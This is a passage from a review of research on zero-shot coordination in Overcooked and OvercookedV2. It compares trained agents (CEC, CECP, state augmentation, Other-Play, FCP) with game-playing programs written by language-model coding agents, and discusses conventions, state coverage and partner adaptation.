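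Zhang and colleagues tested CECP in the five standard layouts and in 100 generated kitchens. Neither CECP nor CEC agents had trained in the standard layouts, and the generated kitchens were new to every agent. CECP agents had the highest average cross-play score in both tests. Agents that had trained in only one kitchen failed in the generated ones. CECP also scored highest when paired with models of human players.

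The researchers then had 73 people play in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, one game with each of six types of agent. Teams with CECP agents scored highest in both layouts, and people rated these agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. The comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC in the earlier study with people.

CECP also used seven times as many training steps as a CEC agent, because its six partners and final agent each trained for 3 billion steps. Removing next-state prediction clearly lowered CECP's cross-play score, so part of the improvement over CEC comes from the prediction task. Adding the same task to CEC would show how much the varied partners contribute.

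### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether varied environments are enough to remove conventions. In their foraging game, two agents earn points by meeting at either of two goals, whose positions change. CEC agents did well with their training partners when the goals were in new places, but their scores dropped with unfamiliar partners. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, CEC agents scored about half as much as CECP agents. But in Dual Destination, CEC agents from separate runs had worked together almost perfectly, so the effect of varied environments seems to depend on the game.

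CEC agents in Overcooked had different habits too. Zhang and colleagues looked at a situation in Counter Circuit in which a chef stands below the right-hand pot, holding an onion and facing left. Some agents usually moved left, while others turned towards the pot or used it. In the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise with their onion and others anticlockwise. Ordinary self-play produces the same kinds of disagreement.

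The researchers chose these two situations as examples, but they also measured how much agents' action probabilities differed overall, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Over the five layouts, it averaged 0.299 for the CEC agents that served as partners and 0.309 for an FCP population trained separately in each layout. Training in millions of kitchens therefore hardly made the agents more alike on average, although it did make them more alike in Coordination Ring, where the values were 0.245 and 0.384. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as a choice between two equally short routes.

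Conventions do not fully explain the foraging result either. A CEC agent and its copy always head for the same goal, wherever the goals are. The agent therefore rarely sees a partner waiting at the other goal, and may not have learned to join it there. Moving the goals, even a million times, would not fix this, because the agent would still rarely see a partner behave this way.

### How far the gains depend on coverage

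CEC agents never meet the exact test states during training, because every state of Counter Circuit includes the positions of its pots and dispensers, and the generator never produces that arrangement. Yet Jha and colleagues' CEC agents did better with unfamiliar partners on average than agents with 3 billion steps of practice in the test kitchen. The varied kitchens must therefore have helped the network generalise to states similar to those it trained on, and the poor results with unfamiliar walls suggest that the states have to be quite similar.

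Besides changing the states, the new kitchens made conventions tied to particular squares useless and changed the task the agent had to learn. Some generated kitchens have the onions next to the pot, for example, which makes a first delivery much easier to discover. Any of these changes could improve cross-play, so an improvement from new kitchens is weaker evidence about state diversity than the improvement Gessler and colleagues got by changing only the starting states.

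CECP's agents also learned to adapt to their partners, which wider coverage alone would not teach them. In one state in Coordination Ring, the agent was carrying an onion, the top pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually used the right-hand pot, which was nearer, presumably because the partner would bring more onions. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to go to the top pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. The kitchen looked the same in both cases, and the better choice depended on what the agent had seen its partner do earlier in the game.

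The foraging game would be a good place to separate the effects of inexperience from those of conflicting conventions. Researchers could train CEC agents with copies of themselves as before, but start some games with the two agents already waiting at different goals. If the agents then worked well with unfamiliar partners, the original failures would have come mostly from inexperience. If each pair of copies learned its own rule for who should move, and unfamiliar partners kept swapping places or waiting for each other, the remaining failures would come from conflicting conventions.

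## Where broad coverage of states is not enough

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game, in which both chefs see everything, is a poor test of coordination. They built a harder version, OvercookedV2, in which one chef has information the other needs. Agents with broad experience of the game's states can still fail there because they may not understand each other.

### What the new version changes

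In the new tasks, a chef sees only the squares within two cells of its own. There are two recipes, each using three units of a single ingredient. The game picks one at random, displays it where only one chef can see it, and picks again after every correct delivery. The chefs start on random squares, facing random directions. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

Because the recipes and starting squares are random, a memorised list of moves no longer works. A limited view has much less effect by itself. Gessler and colleagues trained agents in the five original layouts with a limited view and random starts. When paired with copies of themselves, these agents did about as well as earlier agents that saw the whole kitchen, or better. Working with an unfamiliar partner that keeps moving out of sight is harder. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention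 of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. Their agents had the highest average scores in three games with limited views, including a version of Overcooked.

The penalty is meant to stop a cook who can reach everything from ignoring its partner and delivering the two soups in turn. Gessler and colleagues write that this strategy would earn zero points on average with the penalty. Under their rules, it should earn slightly more, because the recipe stays the same after a wrong delivery and the next soup in the alternation is therefore always correct. On average, the cook would deliver one wrong soup for every two correct ones, and earn about a third of the points that a cook who always knew the recipe would earn for the same number of soups. A negative score is therefore worse than the cook could do without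 any communication.

The six tasks are of three kinds, each with a simple and a more complex layout.

| Kind of task | What helps the uninformed chef |
|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination (Simple, Ring) | A button displays the recipe for a short time, at a small cost in points |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation (Simple, Wide) | The game signals when a delivery was correct |
| Demo Cook (Simple, Wide) | The informed chef can start the soup, so that the pot shows which ingredient to use |

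The grounded tasks are a longer version of the Cat-Dog game, with the button in place of the barrier.

### How two trained agents misread each other

In Test-Time Simple, the cook can reach the ingredients, plates, pot and serving area but can't see the recipe. The informed chef can see it and can put objects on counters the cook can see. Suppose the recipes are onion soup and broccoli soup, and pair A has learned that an object on the middle counter means onion and an empty counter means broccoli. Pair B has learned the opposite. Each pair delivers about seven correct soups per game and scores around 140.

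Now the informed chef from pair A plays with the cook from pair B, and the recipe is onion. The chef puts an object on the middle counter, and the cook makes broccoli soup and loses 20 points. The recipe is still onion, so the chef leaves the object there, and the cook makes broccoli soup again. After seven soups, they have lost 140 points.

Both agents have often seen the middle counter full and empty. As in the Cat-Dog game, more practice with those states would not help, because the object's meaning depends on who put it there.

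A more flexible cook could solve the problem after one delivery. With only two recipes, a wrong soup is as informative as a correct one, so the cook could remember what was on the counter and interpret it the opposite way next time. But if the chef also reversed its code after the mistake, they would still disagree. At least one of them has to keep its code long enough for the other to learn it.

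Inexperience still plays a part, because an agent that has learned its copy's code rarely delivers the wrong soup and so gets little practice at reacting to mistakes. State augmentation, which starts self-play games from states saved during cross-play, is unlikely to provide this practice. A saved state records what is on the counters but not what the partner meant by it, and the agent presumably starts from it with a blank memory. Its partner is also a copy of itself, using the code it already knows. To learn to interpret new partners, an agent needs varied histories in which the same signal means different things in different games.

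### Scores in the six tasks

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods, using a new network with memory. Each cell gives the average self-play and cross-play scores, in that order. The self-play score for ordinary agents in Demo Cook Wide comes from Chirra and colleagues' reprint of the results.

| Task | Ordinary self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
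| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |
| Grounded Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |

Ordinary agents did well when paired with copies of themselves but had negative cross-play scores in all four grounded and test-time tasks. Gessler and colleagues saw agents use private codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, some agents stopped moving and others kept delivering the wrong soup.

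State augmentation clearly helped only in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score by 76 points. In the other five tasks, the changes ranged from −4 to 38 points, which is small compared with standard deviations of 60 to 124. All four grounded and test-time scores remained negative.

Demo Cook may have benefited more because the useful information is in the state itself. Onions in the pot are good evidence that the recipe is onion soup, whoever put them there. An agent that starts many games with a partly filled pot can learn to continue the soup, much as Bob in the Button Game can learn what an unfamiliar bulb means. The button also has a fixed meaning, but agents that communicate through a free code have no reason to press it, so few saved states would include a displayed recipe.

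Gessler and colleagues take these results as evidence that "mere exhaustive state coverage is insufficient to coordinate well". The experiment doesn't quite test this claim, because state augmentation adds only states that ten similar agents reach with each other. But the example with the two codes leads to the same conclusion for the test-time tasks, since both agents in it already know the states in which they disagree.

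FCP, which trains an agent with a frozen population of self-play partners, was the only method with a positive cross-play score in every task, but its agents scored poorly with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a copy may be an unfamiliar kind of partner for an FCP agent, and that their population, which had three checkpoints from each of eight training runs, may have been too small. The partners' codes probably also conflicted, so the agent could learn little from a signal until it had worked out which partner it was playing with.

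### Other-Play

Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary codes during training. Hu and colleagues explain it with a variation on the lever game, in which nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine better levers. Agents from two separate runs have a one in nine chance of choosing the same one, so they score about 0.11 points on average. They would do better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one both can identify without prior agreement.

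To lead agents to that choice, Other-Play relabels the game separately for each player before every training game. The agent's third lever may be its partner's seventh, so "always pull the third lever" no longer works, even with a copy. The agent π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)),$$

where π<sup>1</sup> and π<sup>2</sup> are its policies for the two players, Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and *J* is the expected score. In the lever game, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 points both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

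The designer has to know these relabellings beforehand. In OvercookedV2 they vary between layouts, and Gessler and colleagues swapped the two recipe ingredients. An onion for one chef could be broccoli for the other, so a code like "an empty counter means onion" would no longer work. Codes such as "I put out the ingredient we need" and "I put out the ingredient we don't need" would both still work, because chefs can follow them whatever the ingredients are called. But an agent that learned one of these codes would misunderstand a partner that learned the other every time. Forkel and colleagues point out that Other-Play can have several incompatible best policies.

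The scores suggest that some codes survived. In the grounded and test-time tasks, Other-Play agents scored between 121 and 175 with copies of themselves but only between −11 and 4 with unfamiliar partners. They lost fewer points to misunderstandings than ordinary agents did but still communicated hardly any useful information.

Some of the remaining conventions may have involved fixed positions in the kitchen. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, repeated the Demo Cook Simple test but changed what agents saw. In the original experiment, an agent received a map of the whole kitchen with everything outside its view left blank, so it could tell where it was. In the new one, it received only the area around itself. Other-Play's cross-play score rose from 47 to 117. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement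 to the new view and report that agents given the old one developed extra conventions tied to fixed positions.

Their ordinary self-play agents scored 104 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 36 in the original study. That is close to the 112 achieved with state augmentation, even though the self-play agents had no added starting states. The comparison is rough because the studies also used different networks and image formats, but what an agent can see of the kitchen may matter as much for its cross-play score as which states it trains on.

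Benintendi and colleagues got their best cross-play score, 132, by adding a form of shared attention to Other-Play. Each agent receives a map of where its partner's network is focusing and learns to focus on the same objects, such as the ingredient its partner is carrying. This gives the agents a signal that does not depend on private conventions. But the partner has to share its map, which a person or an agent with a different design may not be able to do.

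### More randomness in training

A large bonus for random behaviour can make separate training runs more compatible, but it does not solve even Demo Cook Simple, where the pot shows the recipe. In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues trained ordinary self-play agents on this task with a wide range of bonuses, then had them always take their most probable action. The agents with the best self-play score, 209, averaged only 121 with unfamiliar partners, and the best cross-play score at any setting was 125. Cross-play scores matched and eventually exceeded self-play scores only after self-play had become much worse.

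Forkel and colleagues had warned that a bonus large enough to make separate runs compatible can also produce a very poor policy. Demo Cook may be especially vulnerable to this because it depends on communication. If the informed chef adds ingredients almost at random during training, the cook can learn little about the recipe from the pot and has little reason to pay attention to it.

### Programs written by language models

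In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues got far better results without training a new network for the game. They gave large language models the rules of OvercookedV2 and asked them to write a program that plays it. They call the language model and its coding tools a "coding agent". The process has four steps:

1. The model receives a description of the game, including what each chef can see and do, and a template for the program. It has no internet access and cannot read the game's source code.
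2. The instructions tell it to write a program that will play well with partners written independently. It does not receive a strategy.
3. It has two hours to write programs, watch them play with themselves and make changes. It never sees games with another run's program, so it can't measure cross-play.
4. It submits the program it considers most likely to work with unfamiliar partners. The program then plays without further help from the model.

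Each model wrote six programs per task in separate sessions, with instructions worded differently each time. The table shows two of the models' scores alongside the best cross-play score of any trained agents in the study's comparison, which also included MEP and GAMMA. Each cell for the models again gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Task | Best trained agents, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
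|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

Programs written by two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also beat the trained agents in all six tasks. Programs by different models worked well together too, although some pairings scored lower than the programs did with their own copies. Among programs by the same model, the largest gap between self-play and cross-play was in Test-Time Wide, where Claude Opus 5's programs averaged 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play.

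The programs solve the tasks in different ways. In Grounded Simple, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs has the informed chef watch the pot and press the button when the cook needs to start a new soup or is using the wrong ingredient. Each press deducts 5 points, so pressing it once per soup reduces the reward from 20 points to 15. This helps explain why the programs score slightly less with their own copies than ordinary self-play agents that use a code with no penalty. In Demo Cook Simple, one of Claude Opus 5's programs has one chef start the soup with the right ingredient and the other fetch more of whatever is in the pot.

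In the test-time tasks, some programs learn their partner's signalling code during the game. A cook written by Claude Fable 5.1 assigns probabilities to 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner isn't signalling at all, and updates them as it sees which deliveries were correct. Another of Claude Fable 5.1's programs changes its own signals. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the cook starts the wrong soup, the program tries a different arrangement of objects on the counters, up to four times per game.

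### Why the programs are compatible

Chirra and colleagues credit more capable models and repeated revision. Hayler and colleagues had found that older models coordinated poorly even in simple games, but their models wrote each program in one go. In the new study, revised programs had a higher average cross-play score than the first programs tested in all 30 combinations of model and game (two of the games were card games). Revision is not always essential, though. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 185 in Test-Time Wide when it wrote them in one go and 177 after revision.

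Weaker models did worse, especially when the programs had to work out a code during the game. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 82 to 110 with unfamiliar partners in the Demo Cook and grounded tasks, but only 8 and 4 in the test-time tasks.

The instructions also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Like reinforcement learning, these models could find private codes when only a program's score with a copy of itself counted.

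The models' training data might have included the tasks, since the paper on OvercookedV2 appeared in 2025. To check, Chirra and colleagues asked the models to name the six tasks, explain the difficulty of each and draw the kitchens, and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra named none of the tasks and scored 0.10 overall, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six and scored 0.66. Neither drew a kitchen exactly. Yet their programs had similar average cross-play scores over the six tasks, 170 and 176, so knowledge of the benchmark probably does not explain most of the success.

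A model may still use knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers to direct questions, so results in new kitchens are stronger evidence. In two layouts designed for the study, programs written by the three strongest models tested there averaged between 64 and 77 with unfamiliar partners. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 31 and 36 with these partners, but 90 and 80 with copies of themselves.

Shared general knowledge is harder to rule out as a source of help. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs signals the recipe by standing on the left for the first and on the right for the second, and one of GPT-6 Astra's also starts with a code based on position. Models trained on similar text may tend towards the same choices. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded this kind of help from zero-shot coordination by assuming that agents share no labels or background knowledge. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge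 that shared knowledge may help their programs but note that people also rely on it with strangers.

### Whether a program avoids the coverage problem

A program might also do well because its rules apply in states that never came up while the model was testing it. This is an inference from how the programs work, which Chirra and colleagues did not test. The rule "If the pot contains onions, fetch an onion" doesn't mention plates, so it applies to every arrangement of the counters, including those with stray plates. A neural network has to learn from examples that the plates don't matter.

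The hand-designed planner in Knott and colleagues' study supports this idea. Like the coded programs, it did not depend on practice in similar states, and it passed more of the state tests than any trained agent.

But a general rule can also be wrong. In Grounded Simple, the first programs that GPT-5.6 Luna submitted for testing averaged −302 points with unfamiliar partners, perhaps because they kept pressing the button. A rule can also fail to cover a situation, such as a plate blocking the only counter the chef can use. Revision helped, which suggests that the models found such mistakes by watching games, but those games cover a limited set of states, as training games do. In some sessions, Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote other partners to test a program with, which would have exposed the program to more states as well as other codes.

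General rules are also not enough to make programs compatible. Those written for high self-play scores have rules that apply in unvisited states too, yet they had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The better programs probably benefit from both rules that still work in unfamiliar situations and ways of learning what a partner means.

A direct test would be to run the programs in the original Overcooked layouts on Knott and colleagues' tests, including the one that fills the counters with plates. If programs written for self-play passed these tests but still failed with unfamiliar partners, the main cause would be conflicting conventions. If they failed the tests as often as trained agents do, writing the policy as code would not have solved the coverage problem.
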